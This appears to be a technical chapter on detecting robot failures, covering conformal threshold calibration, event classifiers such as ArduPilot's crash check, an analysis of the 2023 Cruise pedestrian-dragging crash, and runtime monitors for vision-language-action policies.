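Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past data without assuming the data follow a bell curve. For a robot, the usual version limits the share of successful runs that have any false alarm. This is much stricter than limiting the rate per reading. A 30-second run at 10 readings a second contains 300 readings. If the readings were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of successful runs would have at least one.

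The method starts with successful runs that the designer did not use to train the monitor. The designer records the highest score in each run and sorts these maxima from low to high. With n runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the maximum in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and α = 0.05. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the 19th-smallest of the 19 maxima, which is the highest. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks highest, which has a probability of 1 in 20. With 18 runs, the formula would require the 19th-smallest of 18 values, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of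 at most 5%.

The same step can set the threshold for a CUSUM. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) takes the highest value the sum reaches in each of 50 successful runs and, for α = 0.1, sets the threshold at the 46th smallest. Each run supplies only one number, so the method needs no assumption about how readings within a run depend on one another. The rounding matters with so few runs. The 46th value gives a false-alarm probability of 5/51, or 9.8%, while the 45th, which is 90% of the way up the list, gives 6/51, or 11.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the simpler quantile, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

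Calibrating on individual readings can fail because readings from the same run resemble one another. 10,000 readings from 19 runs therefore provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent readings would. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for machine-maintenance data, had a target of needless interventions in at most 5% of time windows. In one test on machines recorded until they wore out, the rate averaged 9.8% when thresholds were calibrated on individual windows. Calibrating on whole machine histories brought every monitor below the 5% target on both main datasets.

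### Thresholds that change during a run

One threshold for a whole run can be too high for most of it. Suppose the office robot's anomaly score averages 2 while the arm approaches a parcel and 6 while the gripper closes, because contact always makes the data less regular. A threshold of 7.5 allows for the normal peak during the grasp, but a score of 5 during the approach, though very unusual, would cause no alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes setting the threshold from each run's maximum score as simple but conservative.

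A functional conformal threshold instead follows the score's usual course over a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) first calculates the average score at each time step from one group of successful runs. For each run in a second group, the designer records the largest rise above that average at any time step, then chooses a position in the sorted list as before. If the chosen value is 1.5, adding it to the average gives a threshold of 3.5 during the approach and 7.5 during the grasp, so the score of 5 now triggers an alarm. Because the calculation uses the largest rise in each run, the limit on false alarms still applies to the run as a whole. More elaborate versions widen the gap between the average and the threshold at times when normal scores vary more.

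A varying threshold works only if the runs are aligned. If someone blocks the corridor for 20 seconds, the robot grasps the parcel while the monitor is applying the threshold for a later stage. Liu and colleagues compare aligning runs by time since the start, by the fraction of the run completed, and by a fixed number of stages based on that fraction. The last two require an estimate of how long the run will take. Their monitor also raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its threshold, so if each threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor can flag up to 10% of successful runs.

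A long run has more chances to reach a high score, and failed runs are often long because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found that successful runs in one set of simulated tasks took a median of 13 planning steps, while failed runs took 28. The number of steps alone perfectly separated failures from successes. A threshold on a run's maximum score can therefore seem to detect failures in a test when it is mostly detecting long runs, and by the time a run is that long, it may be too late to help.

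### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee covers a new successful run that is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. The probability of an alarm at any point during such a run is at most α. This probability is an average over the new run and the random draw of the calibration runs.

The average hides a lot of variation when the calibration set is small. With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate averages 5% over many possible calibration sets. But an operator has only one set, and there is about a 13.5% chance that its threshold gives a true rate above 10%. (This is the chance that all 19 runs happen to miss the highest-scoring tenth of normal runs, or 0.9 to the power of 19.)

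The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that produced random scores could satisfy it while catching only about 5% of failures. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a successful run. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) separately labels runs in which the robot goes wrong, recovers and completes the task. If such a run counts as a success, an alarm during the mistake is a false alarm, even though a person watching the robot might well have wanted one.

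Exchangeability is also hard to maintain outside a laboratory. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment or operator behaviour can shift the data, so the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. If the office robot moves to a new building, carries an unfamiliar object or receives an updated policy, its old calibration runs no longer guarantee the promised rate.

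Podolinsky and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They trained a monitor on the internal signals of a VLA and tested it in 14 simulated experiments, each with some tasks that neither the monitor nor its threshold had encountered. With thresholds based on run maxima, the average false-alarm rates were as follows:

| Promised limit | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
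| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% |
| 40% | 37.6% | 69.8% |

On familiar tasks, the average rates stayed within the promised limits, as the theory predicts. Individual experiments varied, though, and only 8 of the 14 stayed within the 20% limit. On new tasks only 3 did, and the average rate was nearly twice the limit. These counts show a trend rather than precise rates, partly because several experiments used the same new tasks.

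Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter method called Learn-then-Test. It uses both successful and failed calibration runs, and accepts a threshold only if there is 90% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one limit and the early-detection rate is above another. With a 20% limit on false alarms, it accepted a threshold in only 7 of the 14 experiments, and with a 10% limit, in none. In those 7, the false-alarm rate on new tasks averaged 15.5%, and 5 of them stayed within the limit. Much of the improvement came from thresholds that made the monitor less likely to raise an alarm, so it caught 37% of failures on new tasks before or as they happened, compared with 62% using the thresholds based on run maxima. When the method accepts no threshold, the operator learns before deployment that the monitor cannot support the requested rates.

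### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A monitor could instead adapt its threshold while the robot works. A simple rule raises the threshold after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every quiet reading:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1[alarm] − α)

The step size η controls how fast the threshold moves. If alarms are more frequent than α, the threshold rises until they become rarer. This keeps the long-run alarm rate close to α even when conditions change, and nobody has to label the new data.

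*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that the same mechanism hides lasting faults. Suppose a damaged bearing permanently raises the score by 1, and η is 0.1. Each extra alarm raises the threshold by 0.1, so after about ten extra alarms the threshold has also risen by 1 and the alarm rate returns to normal, although the bearing is still damaged. A fault that grows slowly causes only a small increase in the alarm rate that an operator could easily overlook. The Kalman filter in the lobby adapted to the faulty lidar in much the same way. An operator who uses an adaptive threshold therefore needs a separate limit on how far it may move without an inspection.

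### The cost of false alarms

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. In the example of 1,000 deliveries, the monitor stops the robot 49 times needlessly and 18 times for a real failure, or about 2.7 needless stops for each useful one. If every alarm comes early enough to prevent the failure, the monitor is worth having only if preventing a failure does more than 2.7 times as much good as a needless stop does harm. The monitor is easy to justify if the robot might hit someone, but harder to justify if the usual failure is a parcel on the wrong shelf.

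A needless stop can be disruptive or dangerous. The Hello Robot arm that halted in mid-movement only interrupted its user's work, but a car that brakes hard on a clear road could be hit by the car behind. On the Hakuto-R lunar lander, a single false alarm about a working altitude sensor contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

Even small automatic corrections can interfere with a robot that is doing well. Gupta warns that a common hand-set speed limit alters a significant fraction of the movements in expert demonstrations. He instead calibrated limits from data and tested them on a simulated two-armed robot, which succeeded in 31 of 50 attempts without the limits and 28 of 50 with them. The difference could easily be chance, but a test this small could also miss a real loss of several percentage points. The number of speed violations did not help predict which attempts would fail, so there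 was little benefit to justify a possible drop in the success rate.

Using more than one threshold can make false alarms less disruptive. The office robot could slow down at a low score, ask a person to check the camera at a higher one, and stop only at the highest. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the response based on the kind of failure the monitor predicts, such as a retry for a missed grasp and a stop for a more dangerous failure. A false alarm that slows the robot for two seconds is much less disruptive than one that leaves it standing in a lift doorway, so the threshold for slowing down can be lower.

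## Detecting collisions and other events

A high anomaly score shows that something unusual is happening, but the right response depends on what it is. The office robot can carry on after rolling over a cable, but it should stop if it has hit someone's ankle. An event classifier is a rule or trained model that identifies what happened, such as a frontal collision or a fall.

### From a sensor stream to a named event

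Suppose the robot clips a door frame, and the knock slows it at 12 m/s² for 0.06 seconds. At 100 readings a second, the knock spans six accelerometer readings. The software divides the readings into half-second windows, starting a new one every tenth of a second. Because the windows overlap, at least one contains the entire knock.

For each window, the software computes features, numbers that summarize the readings. The highest deceleration in a window with the knock is 12 m/s², far more than in the robot's normal braking. The average is 12 × 0.06 / 0.5 = 1.4 m/s², which ordinary braking could easily produce, so a classifier given only averages would miss the knock.

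Other features help identify the event. Deceleration along the robot's forward axis suggests a frontal collision, while a sideways jolt suggests a hit from the side. An accelerometer reads 9.8 m/s² at rest on the floor and close to zero in free fall, so if movers dropped the robot from 20 cm, the readings would stay near zero for 0.2 seconds and then spike.

A threshold rule for the door frame could report a frontal collision if peak forward deceleration exceeds 8 m/s². A classifier instead learns the boundary between events from labelled examples.

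The last step merges repeated detections. Each moment belongs to five overlapping windows, so a single knock produces five detections. The software might treat detections less than half a second apart as one event, but this can hide a second event. If the robot hits a person's leg and a wheel rolls over their foot 0.4 seconds later, the log shows only one collision.

### Fixed limits in a drone autopilot

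The open-source drone autopilot ArduPilot uses a short rule to detect crashes. According to ArduPilot's *Crash Check*, the software for multi-rotor drones switches off the motors when all of these conditions hold for two full seconds:

- the motors are armed
- the software has not registered a landing
- the drone is not in the ACRO or FLIP flight mode
- the drone is not accelerating by more than 3 m/s²
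- the actual lean angle differs from the desired one by more than 30 degrees

The rule limits acceleration because it is meant to detect a drone that has already hit the ground, not the violent deceleration of the impact. A drone lying on its side is badly tilted and hardly accelerating, while one that is still falling accelerates at up to 9.8 m/s². The two-second requirement filters out brief disturbances, but it also lets the propellers keep turning for two seconds near any bystanders.

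Other situations can meet the same conditions. ArduPilot advises users to disable the check if lean errors above 30 degrees are likely, for example when a drone carries a guide wire from one mountain peak to another. The wire can hold the drone at the wrong angle without much acceleration, and the check would then cut the motors in mid-air.

The limits also depend on the vehicle. For aeroplanes, ArduPilot's *Crash Detection* uses sudden forward deceleration and suggests a threshold of 25 m/s², about 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity, for electric models that vibrate little, and a higher one for petrol models. For underwater vehicles, ArduPilot's *Crash Check* keeps the limits of 30 degrees and two seconds but lets the operator choose a warning instead of a shutdown.

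All these rules rely on the software's estimate of the vehicle's motion. In the forum thread *Flight Termination triggered due to attitude failure*, a user of PX4, another open-source autopilot, reported that the software had calculated a large tilt that never happened. When the estimate passed the 60-degree limit, the autopilot ended the flight. Another participant suspected a failed motor, so the original cause is uncertain.

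### Learning from labels that a rule produced

Threshold rules can also supply training data. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used them instead of human labelling to train a small wheeled robot to navigate. The robot drove under random commands for 42 hours, 34 in an urban area and 8 off-road. After each collision, a simple program made it back up and turn.

A labelling program then went through the recordings, at four time steps per second, and applied three rules:

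| Label | Where | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Urban area | The lidar measures an obstacle close by |
| Collision | Off-road | Acceleration and rotation rate suddenly drop |
| Bump | Both | Rotation rate exceeds a threshold |

Kahn and colleagues trained a neural network on these labels. It takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predicts whether each future step will cause a collision or a bump. The network can therefore predict events that the rules can label only after the sensors have registered them. A planner then chooses movements that lead towards the goal with a low predicted risk of collisions and bumps.

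In the urban tests, this robot and a lidar-guided alternative both reached the goal in all 25 attempts. The network-guided robot had a smoother ride, with an average bumpiness of 8.7 compared with 13.3, because its network had learned from camera images that paved paths are smoother than grass. Off-road, the lidar-guided robot sometimes turned on the spot, detected grass in every direction and stopped, while the network-guided robot almost always reached the goal. The tests did not measure how accurately the robots detected collisions.

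The network's success off-road depended on the labelling rule. Kahn and colleagues used the motion sensor there because the lidar rule classified grass as an obstacle. With the lidar rule, the training data would have contained collisions that never happened, and the network would have learned to predict them.

The mathematics of training shows why. For events that either happen or do not, Kahn and colleagues used cross-entropy as the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Suppose a share f of similar situations carries the label "collision", and the network predicts a collision with probability p. The average loss is

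loss = −[f·ln(p) + (1 − f)·ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p = f. If the rule labels 30% of harmless drives through grass as collisions, the best prediction by this measure is 30%, although the true collision rate is zero. More data labelled by the same rule only brings the network's prediction closer to 30%. Random labelling mistakes do less harm if they are equally common everywhere, because they shift all the predictions but leave the ranking of safe and dangerous routes unchanged.

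A test whose labels come from the same rule as the training labels cannot reveal the rule's mistakes, since a network that reproduces every mistake gets a perfect score. The designer needs a sample of events that people labelled from video or another kind of sensor recorded. This sample would also help show what a label actually means. In the urban area, for example, BADGR's "collision" label meant that an obstacle was close, because Kahn and colleagues wanted to avoid damaging property.

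### Detecting anomalies in assisted feeding

A designer can avoid needing labelled failures by training a detector only on normal runs. *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) describes such a detector for a PR2 robot that fed people with a spoon or fork. The robot recorded 17 signals covering sound, the force on the utensil, the torque in seven joints, and the positions of the spoon and the person's mouth.

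Their neural network compresses the recent signals into three numbers, then uses those numbers to reconstruct the range of values it expects for each signal. For one signal x with an expected value μ and standard deviation σ, the anomaly score is

score = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln(σ) + constant

The score rises when a reading is far from its expected value. The network was trained only on normal feedings, so it reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly. If the spoon hits someone's face, for example, the force rises well above the reconstructed value.

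The threshold varies with the robot's progress. A second model uses the three numbers to estimate the normal score for the current stage of the feeding, and the designer adds a fixed margin to that estimate to set the threshold. Because the threshold depends on the estimated stage rather than on elapsed time, it can still fit the current stage when the person pauses before taking a bite. At the same false-alarm rate, this method detected more anomalies than a fixed threshold.

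Park and colleagues tested the detector on 352 feedings with eight people. Of these feedings, 160 included one of 12 kinds of anomaly, such as a blocked view of the face, a spoon collision or a frozen robot. They used another 1,203 normal feedings for initial training. The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.871, which means that a randomly chosen anomalous feeding would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 87% of the time. The next-best method reached 0.808 on the same 17 signals.

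The detector still reached 0.856 with only four hand-picked features. The small improvement with 17 signals may not come from the signals alone, because that version also had the 1,203 extra feedings. Two other methods performed slightly worse with 17 signals than with four.

The detector gives all 12 problems the same label, "anomaly", including a loud noise in the room and a spoon pressed against a face. The robot would need another classifier to respond to them differently. The anomalies were also partly staged, since able-bodied participants followed instructions on how to cause them but chose the timing and force themselves.

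### Rules and learned classifiers compared

Neither experiment compared a hand-set rule with a learned classifier on the same events. The CoPRE tests of 2026 come closer. In those tests, a learned predictor detected far more contacts with stacks of books than a physical model did. But both methods detected contact by applying a threshold to the difference between predicted and estimated torque, so the tests mainly compared two ways of predicting torque. Neither method identified what the arm had touched.

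A rule has practical advantages that such a test does not measure. An engineer can read ArduPilot's five conditions and work out in advance that a guide wire will cause trouble. The rule also needs no recordings of crashes. With a learned classifier, the engineer has to find cases like the guide wire by testing, but the classifier can combine 17 signals in ways that would be very hard to write by hand.

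Training data are especially hard to collect for serious accidents. Kahn and colleagues assumed that their robot could learn only about events it had experienced and that a few collisions were acceptable, but a robotaxi company cannot let its cars hit pedestrians to collect training data.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The times below count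 from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

The car and a human-driven Nissan had waited side by side at a red light. At −7.9 seconds, after the light had turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The car's software predicted that she would clear the car's lane in time, and the car kept accelerating. She cleared that lane but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. At −4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for one. The Nissan hit her at −2.9 seconds, at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), and its driver later fled.

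The software lost track of the pedestrian 2.0 seconds before impact and afterwards recognized her only intermittently. At 0.78 seconds before impact, she entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian at 0.3 seconds before impact. It still detected something in the road ahead, and at 0.25 seconds before impact it sent steering and braking commands. The car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

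The collision detection software wrongly classed the impact as a side collision. The left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped at 1.78 seconds. It began to pull over 0.05 seconds later, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The wrong label led directly to this movement. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response partly based on the location of the impact, and in many cases it pulled the car out of traffic. Luu's notes on the investigation quote Exponent's finding that the side-collision label caused the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. There was also a mapping error in which, according to Cruise, the software failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

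A wheel-slip alarm led the car to stop. At 3.8 seconds the left front wheel began to spin because the trapped pedestrian was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds the software entered a degraded mode that slowed the car gradually, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without the alarm, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 m).

### What the sensors recorded and what the software concluded

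Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that looked only for faulty parts would have found nothing. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was...* (2024) quotes the investigators' explanation of the wrong label. Just before impact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. The sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

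| Time | What the sensors recorded | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Just before impact | Lidar: a raised leg, bent towards the next lane | Pedestrian beside the car, so a side collision |
| 0.23 s | Anti-lock brakes activate as the wheel runs over her | No change in the planned response |
| 0 to 8.8 s | Left camera: her feet and lower legs | Legs detected briefly, but never classified or tracked |
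| 3.8 to 5.8 s | One wheel turns at a different speed from the others | Failed wheel speed sensor; slow to a stop |

The last conclusion was wrong too. The wheel speeds really did differ, but the diagnostic attributed the difference to a broken sensor. The Hakuto-R lander's software also mistook a correct reading for a sensor fault, and there the mistake contributed to the crash. In San Francisco it happened to limit the harm, since a suspected sensor fault was a reason to stop. (The Autopian quotes the law firm's report as placing the spinning wheel at the rear, but the car was a front-wheel-drive Chevrolet Bolt, which supports Koopman's account.)

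A person could recognize the event from the recordings. Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, and one reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The car was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them.

### The recall and the crash reports

On 2 November 2023, Cruise submitted a recall report for all 950 of its driverless systems with the collision detection software. It described the defect as an unwanted pullover that could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 40,000 miles a year, such collisions would happen somewhere between once every two and a half years and almost four times a year.

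The remedy was a software update that, according to Cruise, would have kept the car where it was on 2 October. Cruise had already installed the update on its supervised test cars, and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning it to service. The recall report does not explain how the new software recognizes a person under the car, or how often it would leave a car standing in traffic unnecessarily.

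Cruise's own staff were also slow to establish what had happened. The first two videos the car sent lasted 3 and 14 seconds, and neither showed the drag. The company initially rated the crash as minor. According to Luu, an engineer reported at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved again after its first stop and that the picture in its video moved vertically.

Later that morning, more than 100 employees knew about the drag, but Cruise left it out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It included the drag in its 30-day report. In meetings with officials, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video of the whole crash, but connection problems interrupted several showings and its staff did not mention the drag. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise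 intended to mislead regulators.

### Whether Cruise could have foreseen the crash

Cruise maintained that its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. In internal discussions that Koopman quotes, staff thought it unreasonable to expect that the Nissan would speed up, hit her and send her into the next lane. The company's chief executive called the crash an "edge case", a situation too unusual to plan for in the normal way. Exponent gave this position some support. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports its finding that the car could not have predicted the accident.

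Koopman replies that a robotaxi has to cope with dangerous events that other people cause, even when nobody can predict their exact course. The software had tracked a pedestrian standing in a traffic lane with a car heading towards her. She might equally have seen the Nissan and run back in front of the Cruise car. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also points out that, according to Exponent itself, the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane was a contributing factor.

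The car also had a chance to avoid her after she entered its lane. Exponent calculated that immediate braking at −0.78 seconds would have prevented contact. A rough calculation gives the same result. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 4.2 m to stop. She was 6.6 m away, which left about 0.28 seconds for the software and brakes to react, but the software took 0.53 seconds to send the braking command.

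Cruise's argument is weakest for the drag, because preventing it did not require predicting what the Nissan would do. The software had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, lost track of her, and then detected a collision. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

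## Predicting failures of learned robot policies

Collisions and falls show up in force and motion readings, but many failures of a learned policy do not. If the office robot gently sets a parcel on the middle shelf instead of the top one, the torque and position residuals stay near zero. A physical model predicts how the arm will move after a command, but not whether the command suits the task.

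Monitors for learned policies therefore need other evidence. Researchers have tried using the policy's successive plans, the activity inside its network, camera images of the work, and predictions of the next action's results.

### Disagreement between successive plans

Many recent policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, take new camera images and plan again. If a policy plans five steps and carries out two, the last three steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first three of the new one. In normal operation, these overlapping steps should roughly match.

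Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel on this idea. One difficulty is that many policies choose at random among several good plans. A policy might pass a chair on the left half the time and on the right the other half, so two single plans can differ by chance. Sentinel therefore generates a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one over the steps they share. Its score is a running total:

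score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

Like a CUSUM, the total responds to small inconsistencies that persist. Its threshold comes from conformal prediction on successful attempts.

Generating batches is slow for a large VLA. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a rival monitor, puts the original batch size at 256 plans and reports that a VLA called π0-FAST takes 2.2 times as long to generate ten plans as one. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this cost by comparing only the plans that the policy produces anyway. For one coordinate of the gripper's position, their raw score is

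raw score = (average of |old plan − new plan|) / v

Here v is the gap between the highest and lowest positions in the shared part of the new plan, with a minimum value for a robot that is hardly moving. Dividing by v makes a disagreement count for more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. The monitor averages the result over three coordinates and then smooths it:

score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × raw score

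For example, suppose the office robot plans to move its gripper towards a shelf through positions at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 cm. It carries out the first two steps and plans again. Considering only this coordinate, the new plan might agree with the old one or reverse it:

| Plan | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Average difference | v | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 14 | 16 | 18 | | | |
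| New plan that agrees | 14.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| New plan that reverses | 13 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the plans keep agreeing this closely, the smoothed score settles at 0.125. One reversal raises it only to 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.31, well below a threshold of 1. This is useful because a robot sometimes has a good reason to change its plan. If every new plan reverses the last one, the score passes the threshold at the sixth reversal.

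In one of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, two mobile arms had to close a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts. Sentinel's consistency score caught 99% of the failures and gave false alarms in 7% of the successes. Three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the robot's observations were gave a false alarm in every success, since a policy can succeed even when its observations are anomalous.

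Consistency is much less informative when a policy keeps making the same mistake. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the score caught only 44% of them. Its performance also varies between policies. With batches of ten plans, *SAFE* reports an AUROC on new tasks of 0.85 for π0-FAST but 0.48, about chance, for the related VLA π0. This is probably because the two fail differently. Ma and colleagues observed that π0-FAST often swings about excessively, while π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, which can produce very consistent plans. The method does not work with OpenVLA, which plans only one action at a time.

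### The policy's internal activations

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. The SAFE monitor uses the activations from a VLA's last layer, just before the network converts them into movements. In its simpler version, the score is

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

In this formula, e₁ to e_t are the activations at each planning step so far, g is a small neural network that reduces each step's activations to one number, and σ maps that number to between 0 and 1. If each normal step adds 0.02 to the score and each step after a missed grasp adds 0.6, ten normal steps bring the score to 0.2, and three steps after a missed grasp then bring it to 2.0. Training adjusts g so that the score rises quickly in failed attempts and stays low in successful ones.

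One such monitor can cover many tasks only if failures at those tasks share some feature in the network's activations. *SAFE* provides some evidence that they do. In π0-FAST, activations from failing attempts at different tasks fell in the same region, and in one example the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

The simulated experiments used OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks, and another version of π0 on shorter tasks. For LIBERO-10, the monitor was trained on seven tasks and tested on three new ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. A physical test used a Franka arm running π0-FAST on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. The same version of SAFE again ranked first among the methods compared and added less than a millisecond to each planning step.

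VLA-FAIL uses activations without needing any failures. Its second score has the same form as the chi-squared test value for sensor residuals:

z = (f − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(f − μ)

Here f is the current activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the policy's training data for the task. This score tends to work better than plan consistency when the policy retries an action endlessly or falls back on default movements that don't fit the scene. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. According to Seligmann and colleagues, it can still miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because both the plans and the activations may look normal.

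An operator cannot tell from these scores what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers name a feature if it reliably coincides with a concept such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and check the names on separate recordings. The monitor records how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off, then combines these numbers in a weighted sum.

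For example, if the gripper closes short of a bowl, a person watching cannot tell whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or closed the gripper too early. If the "gripper closing next" feature is active but the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, the monitor reports that the policy closed the gripper too early.

To test whether OpenVLA used such features, Ahmed and colleagues held them at high values while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. When used to detect failures of the VLA π0.5, the features provided an explanation without reducing accuracy. They reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the raw activations, and gave half as many false alarms. However, the monitor can describe a failure only in terms of concepts that the researchers chose in advance.

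### Camera images and visual judges

A monitor can also judge a robot's work from video. Sentinel's second component gives a vision-language model the task description, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model, which needs no robot-specific training, reasons about the robot's progress and outputs "ok" or "failure".

The video is essential. When GPT-4o, the model used in the box-closing test, received only one image, it classed every attempt as a failure. With video, it caught 77% of the failures and correctly passed 91% of the successes. A response took 14 seconds on average, so Agia and colleagues assigned it the slower failures, such as stalling or drifting away from the task, and left erratic movements to the consistency score. In tests with mostly slow failures, adding the visual judge raised the share caught from 44% to 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by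 7%. (Training a policy to satisfy a visual judge creates a different problem, which a later section covers.)

*RoboMonitor* replaces the general-purpose judge with a dedicated network. The network first learns from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then from a small set in which people have marked the task phase, any failure and completion. With 52 labelled attempts at four tasks, it correctly identified the current phase 93% of the time.

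RoboMonitor was less successful at detecting failures. With 52 labelled attempts, its average precision for failures, a measure of how many alarms are right across all thresholds, was 46%. Another network, Robometer, reached 59% with the same labels. With 100 labelled attempts, RoboMonitor's average precision rose to 72%. Failures are rare in most robot recordings, so a small labelled set may contain too few of them to learn from.

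### Forecasts of the next action's result

In the three approaches above, the monitor evaluates what the policy is planning or what has already happened. A forecasting monitor uses a learned model of the scene, often called a world model. Its inputs are the current images and the planned action, and it predicts what the cameras will record afterwards. The monitor can judge the predicted result before the robot moves, or wait and compare it with the actual result:

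score = average of |predicted image features − actual image features|

This is a residual like the one for joint torque, except that a neural network predicts images instead of a physical model predicting forces. Like the torque residual in the shelf example, the score stays low if the robot puts the parcel on the wrong shelf exactly as forecast. Judging the forecast itself could catch this mistake, but requires both a good forecast and a reliable judge.

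ReAP, the October 2026 work from the first section, uses the forecast result of the next action as evidence. Foresight, another 2026 detector, by Ma and colleagues, uses a forecasting model's internal representations for long tasks. RoboMonitor learns to forecast image features in its first training stage but discards the forecasting component before deployment.

Seligmann and colleagues object that such monitors need an additional trained model, and that their scores require a lot of computation and are noisy when they depend on images. A forecasting model can also make its worst predictions in unfamiliar scenes, which is when the policy most needs monitoring. Even so, a forecast can provide a warning before an action causes damage, and it can help decide whether to block the action.

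### What each monitor needs for training

Developers usually have recordings of successful attempts from testing a policy. Failures are harder to collect because they can break things, and marking when each one began takes time.

| Monitor | Evidence | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues | Successive plans; video | Successful attempts for the threshold; a task description for the judge |
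| Seligmann and colleagues | Successive plans; activations | The policy's training data; calibration attempts for the thresholds |
| *SAFE* | Activations | Successes and failures, labelled as whole attempts |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Sparse features | Successes and failures, with the stages of the task marked automatically |
| Ma and colleagues | Activations | Marked failure times for 15% of attempts |
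| Podolinsky and colleagues | Activations | Marked time and type of every failure |
| *RoboMonitor* | Camera images | Unlabelled recordings; phases, failures and completion marked in 52 or 100 attempts |

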